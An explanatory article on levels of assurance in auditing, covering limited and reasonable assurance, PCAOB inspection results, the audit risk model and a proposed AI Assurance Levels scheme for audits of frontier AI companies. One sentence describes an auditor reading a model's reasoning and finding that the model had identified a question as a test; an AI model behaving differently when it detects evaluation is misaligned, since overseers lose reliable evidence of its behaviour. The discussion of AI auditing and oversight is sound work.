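# Levels of assurance in auditing, and the AI Assurance Levels

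## What an audit is and what its level of assurance states

An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party to assure others that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets certain standards. The most familiar audits are of companies' financial statements, but food producers and aircraft makers undergo similar examinations. An audit's level of assurance is the degree of confidence that people can reasonably place in its conclusion, given its scope and the auditor's access and methods. Financial auditors have long used two levels. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, and a large group of co-authors proposed four, the AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4), for audits of companies that build frontier AI. They define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than about a year behind the best available.

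Most people depend on examinations like this without reading them. In Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), Brundage gives the example of a vacuum cleaner. Independent laboratories have tested its batteries for fire risk, and the buyer, who could not run the test, relies on the result.

### The parties and the parts

Every audit involves an auditee (the organisation under examination), an auditor, and the people who will rely on the report, such as investors, customers, insurers or regulators. The Australian standard-setter AUASB includes these users in its definition of an assurance engagement, the wider class to which audits belong. The conclusion must serve users "other than the responsible party". A check that a manager orders on her own department, and that only she will read, is therefore advice rather than an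 audit. The users can still belong to the auditee. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants for England and Wales, gives the example of a board that wants assurance about operations run by management, and treats the board and management as separate parties.

The auditee also has duties. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 200* (2026), the current Irish edition of the basic international standard for financial audits, bases the audit on the premise that management accepts responsibility for preparing the accounts and for the internal controls behind them, and will give the auditor all the relevant information it knows of and unrestricted access to staff. The audit does not relieve management of these responsibilities.

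Besides the parties, ICAEW lists a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report among the elements of any assurance engagement. Suppose an AI company has promised in a published policy that a safety committee will approve every model before release. The subject matter is the company's release decisions over the past year, and the criterion is the policy. The evidence might be committee minutes, release logs and interviews with engineers. The report gives the auditor's conclusion on whether the company kept its promise.

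The subject matter of an audit must be something that an auditor can identify, measure consistently against the criteria and gather evidence about. An auditor can check whether a committee approved each release, but can't check whether a company is "responsible" until that question is made more specific. Criteria can also be inadequate because they require too little. The AI Assurance Levels paper gives the example of a company whose only claim is that it thought about safety before deploying its system. An auditor could confirm that claim without anyone learning anything useful, so the paper recommends that auditors measure companies against laws and industry practice as well as the companies' own promises.

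IAASA's standard calls the quantity of evidence its sufficiency and the quality its appropriateness. Appropriateness consists of relevance and reliability. For example, forty interviews about a safety committee with people who never attended it would provide plenty of evidence, but its quality would be very poor.

### Assessment, evaluation, verification and audit

Writers on AI use the word "audit" loosely. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies it to exercises in which outsiders could only query a system and observe its outputs. The AI Assurance Levels (AAL) paper reserves the word for something more demanding and relates three other terms to it.

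Assessment is the broadest term, covering any effort, however informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or the company behind it. Evaluation means measuring or characterising those properties, for example by counting how often a model produces working attack code. Verification means confirming that a particular claim is true, for example by checking a company's stated figure for the computing power used in training against the logs. Both are forms of assessment, but neither is an audit on its own. An audit requires a qualified party to work systematically through an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance to others.

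Under the AI Assurance Levels framework, a frontier AI audit combines evaluation against standards with verification of the company's claims. The auditor must come from outside the company and have access to non-public information. Both are required because the company's own staff know the most about its systems but have a stake in the result, while outsiders with no stake often cannot see enough to judge.

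A good evaluation score doesn't establish that the model the team tested is the one the company sells. Someone has to verify that separately, and a reader who mistakes the score for an audit will probably assume that someone did.

### Materiality, representations and safety cases

Auditors look for material errors. IAASA treats a misstatement or omission as material if it could reasonably be expected, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. Materiality depends on both the size and the nature of the error. In the invented case, a wrong date in the committee's minutes is immaterial, but the release of one powerful model without any approval is material even if the other thirty releases were in order. Financial auditors are not responsible for detecting errors that are immaterial to the accounts as a whole, so accounts that receive a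 clean conclusion may still contain many small mistakes. In audits of AI companies, regulators or hospitals may rely on the report for decisions that are not only economic, and the auditor has to consider what would change those decisions.

A representation is a formal statement by the auditee's staff that the auditor accepts as evidence. The head of safety might state in a signed letter that the company runs no models other than those on an attached list. Such a letter is easy to obtain, but its reliability depends on the signatory's knowledge and honesty. The auditor can test the statement, for instance by comparing the list with records of computer use, or accept it without testing. Much of the difference between a low and a high level of assurance lies in how often the auditor tests representations.

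A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. A company might argue that its chatbot gives no useful help to bomb-makers because a filter blocks their requests, and attach the results of tests in which specialists tried to get round the filter. The structure is useful to an auditor because each step in the argument can be checked. Here, the auditor could check whether the filter runs on every product and whether the specialists had enough time and skill to test it properly.

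### How much of the model the auditor sees

Auditors of AI systems distinguish three degrees of access to a model. With black-box access, they see only its outputs. An auditor might send ten thousand requests through the customer interface and count the harmful answers. Gray-box access adds some of the internals or logs, so an auditor might read the model's intermediate reasoning and find that it had identified a question as a test. White-box access covers everything, including the weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. An auditor could then train a copy of the model a little further to see whether an ability that the company claims to have removed comes back.

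*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum because it gives auditors concrete evidence about the system under audit and lets them query it repeatedly. The paper also calls the results of black-box audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice. That seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the auditor has tested the configuration that customers get. A deployed system is a model plus instructions, filters, tools and settings, and the AAL paper points out that a modest change to any of these can alter the risk while the model stays the same.

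Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access allows stronger attacks on a model and a more thorough interpretation of it. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to training methods, code, documentation, deployment details and the findings of the company's own tests. Without this access, an auditor could study a model closely and still not know who decided to release it.

The meanings of the access labels vary. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, white-box access typically excludes the training data, while the AAL framework's definition includes it. The framework's own usage is not quite consistent either. Its glossary places a model's reasoning traces and its logits (the raw scores from which it computes probabilities) under gray-box access, but its description of AAL-1 mentions both alongside "black-box" access. An auditor who writes "gray-box access" in a report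 should therefore list what that access included.

### Two readings of "level of assurance"

The definition at the head of this section refers to the confidence that people can *reasonably* place in a conclusion. Professional auditing has two grades, limited assurance and reasonable assurance, and limited assurance gives less confidence (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). The AAL scale runs from limited assurance at AAL-1 to very high assurance at AAL-4. Both scales raise the question of whose confidence a grade measures, and the AAL paper gives two answers.

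In the paper's general explanation of levels of assurance, a level describes how confident the auditor is in their conclusions. In its glossary entry for the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a level describes how confident a sceptical third party can be in those conclusions, given the access, evidence and methods of the engagement. Both meanings appear in the paper's account of the individual levels. An AAL-1 audit indicates that *the auditor* has some degree of confidence, while AAL-3 is insufficient for very high stakes because *a very sceptical outsider* would still decline to rely on it.

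An auditor's own confidence usually matches the confidence a reader can draw from her report, but the two can differ. For example, the auditor of the invented company has spent three weeks testing its newest model through the customer interface. She also needs to know whether the company runs other models internally that never went before the committee, and the head of safety signs a representation that it does not. She worked with him for six years at another firm and has never known him to mislead anyone, so she is, say, 97 per cent confident in his statement. An insurer who has met neither of them might reasonably be only 75 per cent confident in it, because the report contains three weeks of testing, one signature and no logs.

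Neither of them is necessarily mistaken. The auditor has evidence about the man's character that the insurer lacks, but she cannot report it in a form that others could check. (Rules on independence might well have kept her off the job, which is one reason to have them.) The level is high if it records her confidence, but much lower if it records how much confidence her work would justify in a stranger. Conversely, a nervous auditor with complete logs may feel less sure than the logs warrant.

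The outsider's reading is better because an audit exists for the people who rely on it. It also makes levels comparable. Two auditors who did the same work should report the same level, even if one is more trusting. IAASA's Irish standard comes close to combining the two readings, because the auditor obtains reasonable assurance, but only by gathering enough appropriate evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level.

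Much of the evidence in a frontier AI audit is confidential, so even on the outsider's reading, the insurer will often see only a summary and must take the auditor's word for the rest. No definition will remove this problem. But on that reading, the insurer has to trust the auditor's honest description of the work, which another auditor could in principle inspect, rather than the auditor's state of mind.

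Some of this looseness may reflect the proposal's early stage. Brundage co-founded a non-profit institute to promote such audits, and in his announcement of it, *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes the paper as only a vision and says that actual auditing standards will need much more detail.

### Why no audit gives certainty

Even the higher of the two professional levels of assurance does not provide certainty. IAASA describes most audit evidence as "persuasive rather than conclusive", and the reasons for this apply at least as strongly to AI companies.

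Auditors rarely examine everything. Suppose the invented company made 1,000 changes to its models in a year, and ten of them skipped a required check. An auditor who draws 50 changes at random has about a 60 per cent chance of drawing none of the ten. A larger sample reduces that chance, but only examining every change on a complete list removes it.

Auditors also have to use judgment to decide which omissions are material, which risks deserve the most time and when the evidence is enough. Training and experience improve these decisions, but two competent auditors with the same files may still reach different conclusions.

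An older edition of the same standard, reproduced by Chartered Accountants Ireland, says that management may withhold relevant information, intentionally or not, so the auditor cannot be certain of having seen it all. Fraud may also involve careful schemes to hide it, and ordinary audit procedures can be ineffective against them. The AAL paper uses the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of showing that nothing material is missing. It says that even AAL-4, which includes surprise inspections and tamper-evident logs, gives no absolute guarantee.

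*ASEB Circular 01*, in which Pakistan's institute of chartered accountants (ICAP) summarizes changes to the international standards, notes that under the revised standard on fraud, an audit's inherent limitations do not reduce the auditor's obligation to obtain persuasive evidence. If a financial auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance and a qualified opinion would not be enough, IAASA requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

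A level of assurance is useful to the extent that it tells a reader where the remaining doubt lies. Casper and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly interpret an audit's results without knowing the auditor's access and methods. The AAL paper adds the assumptions that a reader must still accept before trusting the conclusion. A usable level therefore has to state access, rigour and remaining assumptions. For the insurer, it would state that the auditor had access to the customer interface and one signed letter, tested for three weeks, and did not check the letter against any log. It would also state the remaining assumption, that the head of safety's statement is true. An insurer unwilling to accept that assumption can ask for the logs before writing the policy.

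## Limited and reasonable assurance in professional auditing

*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2013) contains the main international rules for limited and reasonable assurance on subjects other than financial accounts, such as a company's sustainability report or its compliance with a law. IAASB calls the person who does the work a practitioner. People from outside accountancy may use the standard if they are subject to equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. Audits of financial statements have their own standards and always aim for reasonable assurance. Accountants call the limited-assurance equivalent a review.

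### Two levels of engagement risk

The IAASB defines both levels in terms of engagement risk, the risk that the auditor "expresses an inappropriate conclusion when the subject matter information is materially misstated". This includes the risk of approving a false emissions figure, for example, but not the risk of wrongly rejecting a correct one. It also excludes the auditor's own exposure to lawsuits or bad publicity.

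To provide reasonable assurance, an auditor reduces engagement risk to a level that is acceptably low in the circumstances. Limited assurance allows a higher level of risk, as long as it is still acceptable in the circumstances. IFAC's *International Standard on Auditing 200* applies the definition of reasonable assurance to financial statements, where engagement risk is called audit risk.

Neither definition contains a number. The IAASB considers the level of assurance that an auditor plans to obtain "not ordinarily susceptible to quantification" and leaves it to professional judgment. Reasonable assurance depends on how much risk the auditor regards as acceptably low, and limited assurance is defined by comparison with reasonable assurance. Two auditors could therefore follow the standard faithfully and stop work at different points. The difference between the levels is easiest to see in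 the work auditors do, which the standard describes much more specifically.

### Why limited assurance is a range

For limited assurance, the IAASB requires the auditor to plan for a level of assurance that is at least "meaningful", or likely to raise users' confidence to a degree "clearly more than inconsequential". Without this requirement, an auditor could do nothing more than ask the finance director whether the figures were right, and truthfully report that she had learned of no errors.

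Limited assurance ranges from the floor to just below reasonable assurance. The IAASB did not fix a point within this range because users' needs differ between engagements. A bank about to lend a large sum against a reported figure needs more assurance than a trade magazine that wants to print the figure. The subject, the criteria and accepted practice for similar information also affect how much assurance is meaningful.

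The more serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion for users, the more assurance they need for it to be meaningful. The IAASB accepts that the consequences may be so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful, which leaves no level of limited assurance that an auditor could usefully offer.

Two other factors on IAASB's list are less comfortable because they allow a client's budget to influence what counts as meaningful assurance. They are what the party that hired the auditor has asked for and the users' expectation that the auditor will finish quickly and cheaply. Considering both is sensible, since nobody would commission a review that cost as much as an audit. As a safeguard, IAASB keeps the auditor responsible for deciding on the procedures, and the auditor may conclude that the procedures the client requested are not enough.

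If the client's list of procedures is final, the engagement falls into a separate category called agreed-upon procedures. The auditor carries out the listed procedures and reports the factual findings, but draws no conclusion about the subject as a whole. A laboratory would be doing something similar if it ran a fixed set of tests on an AI model and reported only the scores. Its report might be very useful, but it would not provide any level of assurance in the IAASB's sense.

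### One emissions figure at both levels

Suppose a haulage company reports that its lorries emitted 81,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide last year. It calculated the figure by multiplying 30 million litres of diesel by 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide per litre. A bank has promised the company a cheaper loan if its emissions stay below 85,000 tonnes. In January the company bought a new depot, which used 3 million litres of diesel during the year but has never sent its records to head office. The true figure is therefore 89,100 tonnes. The error is material because it would change the bank's decision.

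An auditor engaged for limited assurance must understand the business well enough to identify where a material error is likely to arise, and must consider how the company prepared the figure. She asks the sustainability manager, who explains that each depot sends its fuel totals to head office. She repeats the multiplication and compares fuel with distance driven, quarter by quarter. The IAASB allows her to use aggregated data and to look for the expected trends and ratios with less precision than reasonable assurance would require. If one quarter looks odd, she can ask the manager about it and weigh his answer against what she knows of the business.

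The records omit both the new depot's fuel and its mileage, so the ratio of fuel to distance is exactly what it should be and nothing looks odd in this case. The figure is wrong by 8,100 tonnes even though the auditor has done her work properly.

An auditor engaged for reasonable assurance must identify and assess the risks of material error and design procedures that respond to them. The auditor must also understand the company's internal controls over the figure being audited, judge whether they are well designed, and check that the company has put them into practice. Asking the staff responsible is not enough to establish either point. An auditor who intends to rely on a control, or who cannot get enough evidence any other way, must also test whether the control works.

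Buying a depot creates an obvious risk that the figure is incomplete, so the auditor asks to see how new sites are added to the reporting system. He tries to trace the January purchase through it and finds that no one was responsible for adding the depot. He inspects fuel invoices and writes to the company's fuel supplier, which confirms deliveries of 33 million litres. The supplier kept its records to send bills and has no interest in the company's emissions target, so its letter is much better evidence than the manager's explanation.

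Even this work could have missed the new depot if the depot had bought its diesel from a different supplier, because the first supplier would have confirmed 30 million litres. A sample of invoices from head office would also have missed it, because head office had none of the depot's invoices. The auditor would have needed a list of sites from an independent source, such as vehicle registrations or the contracts for the company's acquisitions.

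The IAASB presents these differences in procedure as typical rather than fixed. An auditor may well inspect invoices for limited assurance, and probably would near the top of the range. At both levels, she must obtain a written representation that the company has given her all the relevant information it knows of, and consider whether the people signing it are likely to be well informed. The sustainability manager would sign in good faith despite never having heard from the new depot.

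Limited assurance restricts the search an auditor plans, but she may not ignore what she happens to find. If she read about the new depot in a newspaper and came to believe that the figure might be materially wrong, she would have to do more work until she could conclude either that the matter was unlikely to make the figure materially wrong or that it had. The weakness is that this duty applies only once she comes across the depot.

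### Positive and negative conclusions

In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor states the conclusion in a positive form. If the haulage company's figure had been correct, he would have written that, in his opinion, the company had prepared it in all material respects in accordance with the stated method. In a limited assurance engagement, the auditor uses a negative form, writing that, based on her procedures and evidence, nothing has come to her attention that causes her to believe the figure is materially wrong.

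The positive sentence is about the emissions figure, so it is false if the figure is materially wrong. The negative sentence is about what the auditor noticed, so it was true when she wrote it about the haulage company, even though the company had left out an entire depot. A reader can infer from it that the figure is materially correct only by assuming that her procedures would probably have revealed a material error.

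The negative conclusion is also worded the same whether the auditor did barely enough work for limited assurance or almost enough for reasonable assurance. The IAASB therefore requires an informative summary of the work performed, and describes an appreciation of that work as "essential to understanding the practitioner's conclusion". A limited assurance report must also warn readers that the auditor did less work than reasonable assurance requires, and that the resulting assurance is substantially lower.

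Readers can therefore learn more from the summary than from the label. Suppose the haulage company's summary read "we compared quarterly fuel use with distance driven, using the company's records". A bank could work out that this check would have missed any site absent from those records. It could not work that out if the summary read only "we performed analytical procedures".

Auditors also commonly give negative conclusions to help companies raise money. Legal 500's *PCAOB Proposes Update Rules Related To Auditor Comfort Letters* (2026) describes how an auditor writes to the banks underwriting a securities issue. The auditor might state that nothing has come to its attention to suggest that the company's long-term debt has risen since the last audited or reviewed accounts. American auditors may currently give this assurance only as of a date less than 135 days after the end of the period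 those accounts cover. In November 2026 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US-listed companies, proposed replacing the fixed limit with one tied to the deadline for the company's next accounts.

The proposal responds to a possible change that would let companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, leaving much longer gaps in which no auditor could write such a letter. Some limit makes sense because an auditor who has not examined the books for five months has had little opportunity for anything to come to her attention. As more time passes, she can more easily write truthfully that nothing has, but that statement becomes less informative.

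### Online platforms and sustainability reports

The European Union has applied the higher level outside accounting. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. The European Commission's delegated regulation on these audits requires reasonable assurance. The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A "negative" opinion means that the platform did not comply, and is unrelated to the negative form of a limited assurance conclusion.

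Some of the obligations are easy to audit. For example, an auditor can check whether a platform has published the required reports. Others require the platform to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as its effects on elections, and it is much less clear what effort would be sufficient. Settling for limited assurance on these obligations would not help, because under the IAASB's standard, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance. Auditors do less work for limited assurance, which does not resolve disagreements about what an obligation requires.

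An auditor may also be unable to reach an opinion on some part of the audit, in which case the Act requires the report to explain why. The report provides no assurance on any obligation for which the auditor gave no conclusion, so a reader who sees "reasonable assurance" on the cover still needs to check each obligation.

The EU requires only limited assurance for companies' sustainability reports. Its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 planned a later move to reasonable assurance if the Commission found that feasible. The simplification that the Commission proposed in February 2025, and that EU lawmakers adopted in early 2026, dropped the planned move in order to contain companies' costs. It also removed most of the companies from the directive's scope.

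Auditors can already report on environmental and social figures at either level, as ICAEW's *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)* explains. ISSA 5000, the IAASB's newer standard specifically for sustainability information, also covers both, so the obstacle was not a lack of professional standards. A company that wants reasonable assurance on its emissions can still buy it.

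A single annual report can therefore contain financial statements with reasonable assurance and emissions figures with limited assurance, sometimes signed by the same firm. A reader who does not know the convention must rely on the wording of the two conclusions and a warning paragraph to learn that the firm did much less work on the emissions figures.

### What readers understand

In an Australian experiment published in 2009, Kristy Hodge, Nava Subramaniam and Jenny Stewart tested how much readers notice such differences by varying the assurance attached to a sustainability report. Readers considered the information more reliable when it had been assured, and had more confidence in it when a leading accounting firm had provided reasonable assurance. This is mildly encouraging for the scale, but it also suggests that readers' confidence depends partly on the firm's name, which does not show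 what the firm did on this occasion.

In a German experiment published in 2012, Anna Gold, Ulfert Gronewold and Christiane Pott gave auditors, financial analysts and students either a full audit report, with its standard explanation of auditors' and managers' responsibilities, or the opinion alone. The auditors disagreed considerably with the other readers about the auditor's responsibilities, and the explanation did not reduce the disagreement. Experienced readers may skip these explanations because they look much the same in every report. If so, readers may also skip the IAASB's mandatory warning that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance, and they are more likely to read a specific summary of the work.

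Accountants call this disagreement the expectation gap, meaning the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do. Brenda Porter, an accounting researcher in New Zealand, divided it into three parts in 1993. Some expectations are unreasonable, because no auditor could meet them at an acceptable cost. Others are reasonable, but the standards do not require auditors to meet them. In the third part, the standards require the work but the auditor fails to do it. The remedies are better explanation for the first part, better standards for the second and better auditing for the third.

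The gap is widest over fraud. Under IFAC's text, reasonable assurance covers material misstatements "whether due to fraud or error", so auditors cannot treat fraud as out of scope. Some have spoken as if finding it were someone else's job. Many people also assume that a clean audit report means nobody has been stealing or falsifying the books, but a careful audit can still miss a well-hidden fraud. If the haulage company's manager had persuaded a friend at the fuel supplier to confirm 30 million litres, the auditor's best evidence would have been false.

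Limited assurance is easier to misunderstand than reasonable assurance. The IAASB requires auditors at both levels to ask the company whether it knows of any actual, suspected or alleged intentional misstatement. A dishonest manager will answer no, and a limited assurance engagement may include little else that would expose a careful fraud. The auditor can then truthfully write that nothing has come to her attention, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that she looked hard for fraud and found none.

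### What inspectors find in American audits

Porter's third part, auditors' failure to meet their own standards, is the easiest to measure because inspectors can check the auditors' files, as the PCAOB does every year at the largest American firms. Its headline figure is the share of inspected audits that appear in Part I.A of its reports. According to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), the firm in these audits "had not obtained sufficient appropriate audit evidence to support its opinion(s)", which means it claimed reasonable assurance without having done enough work to obtain it.

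*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates for the six largest firms. The years are inspection years.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

The deficiency rate across all six firms fell from 26 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent of 312 audits in 2025, according to *Audit Insider* (CAQ, 2026). The CAQ, or Center for Audit Quality, represents American auditors of public companies. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the regulator's staff had found continued improvement across a broad range of firms.

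Even after this improvement, firms signed opinions without enough evidence to support them in about one in eight of the inspected audits. An investor could not have known this from the wording of those opinions, because unsupported and supported positive conclusions read the same. Someone therefore has to check whether an audit provided the level of assurance it states.

The deficiency rate for ordinary American audits is probably well below this figure, because the PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects for their risk of problems and then concentrates on their most difficult parts. Over the three years, inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies in 39 of the 139 EY audits they had selected for risk (28 per cent), but in only four of the 48 they had chosen at random or for a special theme (about 8 per cent). Four cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

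A Part I.A finding also does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The unsupported opinion may be about the company's internal controls, since auditors gave a separate opinion on these in 59 of the 64 EY audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2025. An auditor with too little evidence can also still be right, just as the haulage company's figure might have been correct if the company had never bought the depot.

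The profession relies on this point in its reply. In *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), the CAQ notes that only one of the 312 audits led a company to restate its accounts. It adds that the inspections neither rank firms nor fully assess their work. It also cites its own survey, in which 80 per cent of institutional investors agreed that performance metrics without enough context are inadequate for judging a firm or an audit.

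The single restatement is less reassuring than it first appears. The PCAOB explains that its inspectors often cannot tell whether the accounts were wrong, because they see only the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures and have no direct access to its managers or books. More of the accounts may therefore have been wrong than the one that was restated. Reasonable assurance is also meant to give investors grounds for trusting the accounts before anyone knows whether they are right. An auditor who skipped the work has not provided those grounds, even if the accounts turn out to be correct.

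The firms attribute the improvement to their own efforts. EY told Ho and Flook that its 5 per cent rate was a direct result of a billion-dollar investment in technology and talent, while Deloitte credited its combination of human judgment and AI tools. Better auditing may well explain much of the fall, but the inspection figures can't show how much, because they also depend on how strict the inspectors were.

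CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) raises the suspicion that the PCAOB's board, or possibly the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, removed some of the staff's findings after the firms objected. The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20 per cent to 8 per cent in one year, although the earlier trend pointed to between 14 and 17 per cent. Over the same period, the Commission replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas all four had carried the same date the year before.

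The author concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process. He or she also puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall at 1 in 14,000, which the AI model Claude calculated and the author checked. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the calculation cannot show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or the PCAOB selected easier audits. The PCAOB cautions that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year, because it inspects a different mix of audits each time.

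Part of the recent fall in the rate for the four largest firms only reversed an earlier rise, since the rate was 12 per cent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Smaller firms do much worse. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports problems in about half of the audits inspected at eight mid-sized firms in 2024. In a separate programme for the auditors of brokerage firms, inspectors found faults in 66 per cent of the audits they selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, in a survey of regulators in 52 jurisdictions, the number of listed-company audits with at least one finding has risen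 since 2022.

All these firms work to standards that require the same reasonable assurance, but an investor who reads only the opinion cannot tell which of them provided it. A company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the auditor, can learn more because PCAOB rules allow a firm to show the committee its confidential inspection findings. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post suggests that committees ask which findings in the draft report are missing from the published one.

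## Assurance expressed as a probability

The professional definitions of limited and reasonable assurance refer to risk without giving figures. Accountants have a formula for that risk, though, and some auditors use it to decide how much testing to do. The percentage it produces is easy to misread and leaves out the chance that the auditor relied on something untrue.

### The audit risk model

IFAC defines three risks for each claim in a set of accounts, such as the claim that a company has recorded all its fuel costs. Inherent risk is the claim's susceptibility to a material misstatement, leaving aside the company's controls. Control risk is the risk that those controls will neither prevent such a misstatement nor detect and correct it in time. Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures will miss a misstatement that could be material.

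IFAC calls audit risk "a function" of these risks without specifying the function, and FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 315* (2020), the British standard on assessing risks, keeps that wording. The usual choice is multiplication:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk and control risk exist in a company whether or not anyone audits it. The auditor can only assess them, but she controls detection risk through her work. She therefore chooses a target for audit risk, assesses inherent risk and control risk, and works out how much detection risk she can accept.

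Suppose the auditor of a haulage company's fuel costs wants an audit risk of 5 per cent, and puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. No standard prescribes these figures. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125, so her procedures can have at most a 12.5 per cent chance of missing a material error.

She can use this limit to work out how many invoices to test. Suppose the error is material if at least 5 per cent of the invoices are wrong, and she tests only by drawing invoices at random. If exactly 5 per cent are wrong, the chance that *n* invoices are all correct is 0.95 to the power *n*, which falls below 12.5 per cent at 41 invoices. If she decided that the company's controls were useless, control risk would be 1, acceptable detection risk would fall to 6.25 per cent and she would need 55 invoices. If the controls were excellent and control risk were 0.2,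 she would need only 23.

In practice, auditors combine sampling with other procedures. *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk* (Leslie, 1984) describes an older American formula that left out inherent risk and split detection risk into the risk that comparisons of ratios and trends would miss an error and the risk that tests of individual items would miss it. In Leslie's example, control risk is 0.30 and these two risks are 0.40 and 0.25, which multiply to give an audit risk of 3 per cent.

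The American accountants' institute later added inherent risk as a factor. If inherent risk is 0.25 in the same example, the auditor reaches the 3 per cent target without testing any items, because 0.25 × 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.03. Leslie, who worked at a Canadian accounting firm, thought that a favourable view of the company could not justify such a large reduction in testing.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if each is conditional on those before it. For example, detection risk must be the auditor's chance of missing the errors that got past the company's controls, which may be unusually hard to find. The accounting researchers Cushing and Loebbecke, whom Leslie quotes, doubted that the factors were independent and suggested taking the controls into account when assessing inherent risk.

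Leslie agreed that controls that prevent errors belong with inherent risk, but disagreed that weak controls always mean a high risk of error. A bank that left share certificates on office tables would soon lose them, but a manufacturer of two-tonne concrete supports can leave its yard unfenced because the supports are unlikely to be stolen.

Kinney (1984), in *Discussant's Response to An Analysis of the Audit Framework*, preferred to assess the company's risks together, and used security at Kansas City airport to illustrate why. A security worker could estimate the chance that a plane leaves with a gun on board. But he has never seen passengers board without a search, so he has no basis for estimating how many would bring guns if there were no searches.

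Auditors' own assessments also suggest that the factors are connected. In 2000 research, the accounting professor William Messier found that auditors who assessed inherent risk as higher tended to assess control risk as higher too. The factors therefore can't simply be assessed in isolation and then multiplied, though this pattern isn't necessarily a mistake. IFAC allows auditors to assess the two risks separately or together, in percentages or in words.

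### Why 5 per cent is not the chance that an approved statement is wrong

Imagine that the auditor examines 1,000 companies like the haulage company. With an inherent risk of 0.8 and a control risk of 0.5, 400 of them have a material error that their controls did not correct. She misses 12.5 per cent of these, or 50, and finds the other 350. If she never raises a false alarm, she also approves all 600 sound statements. She therefore gives 650 clean opinions, and 50 of them are wrong:

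chance of error after a clean audit = 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.60) = 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 7.7 per cent

The 5 per cent is the share of *all audits* that end with the auditor approving a false statement, while the 7.7 per cent is the share of *clean opinions* that are wrong. A bank deciding whether to rely on a clean opinion needs the 7.7 per cent figure, because it already knows that the auditor did not find an error.

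Johnstone (1994), in *Audit risk in terms of probabilities*, also distinguishes between two probabilities. Multiplying the factors gives the joint probability that an error occurs and neither the controls nor the auditor catches it. The more useful measure is the conditional probability that a statement contains an error, given that the auditor has accepted it. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, relates the two.

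According to *Audit Risk Modelling* (Woodhead, 1992), American and British auditors used the product of the risks for planning, while the Canadian approach was Bayesian. Leslie compared the results at different starting risks, keeping control risk at 0.30 and the auditor's two risks at 0.40 and 0.25. His figures are also illustrative.

| Chance that a material error arises | Audit risk by multiplication | Chance of error after a clean audit |
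|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.75% | 0.99% |
| 50% | 1.50% | 2.91% |
| 75% | 2.25% | 8.26% |
| 90% | 2.70% | 21.26% |
| 99% | 2.97% | 74.81% |

The difference hardly matters when errors are rare, but it grows as they become more common. If the auditor knew that a material error had arisen and no one had found it, multiplication would still give an audit risk of 3 per cent, when the real chance of error would be 100 per cent.

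Unlike the 7.7 per cent example, Leslie's calculation includes only audits in which neither the company's controls nor the auditor found a material error. Among the 1,000 companies, errors arise at 800, and the controls catch 400 of them. With those 400 set aside, the auditor finds no error at 250 companies. No error arose at 200 of these, and she missed one at the other 50, so the chance of error is 20 per cent. Kinney points out that a more complete model would count the corrected statements as sound, as the 7.7 per cent calculation does.

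Both figures are correct, but for people with different information. A bank that knows only that the opinion was clean should use 7.7 per cent. An auditor who also knows that the controls caught nothing should be more worried, because errors usually arise at this company.

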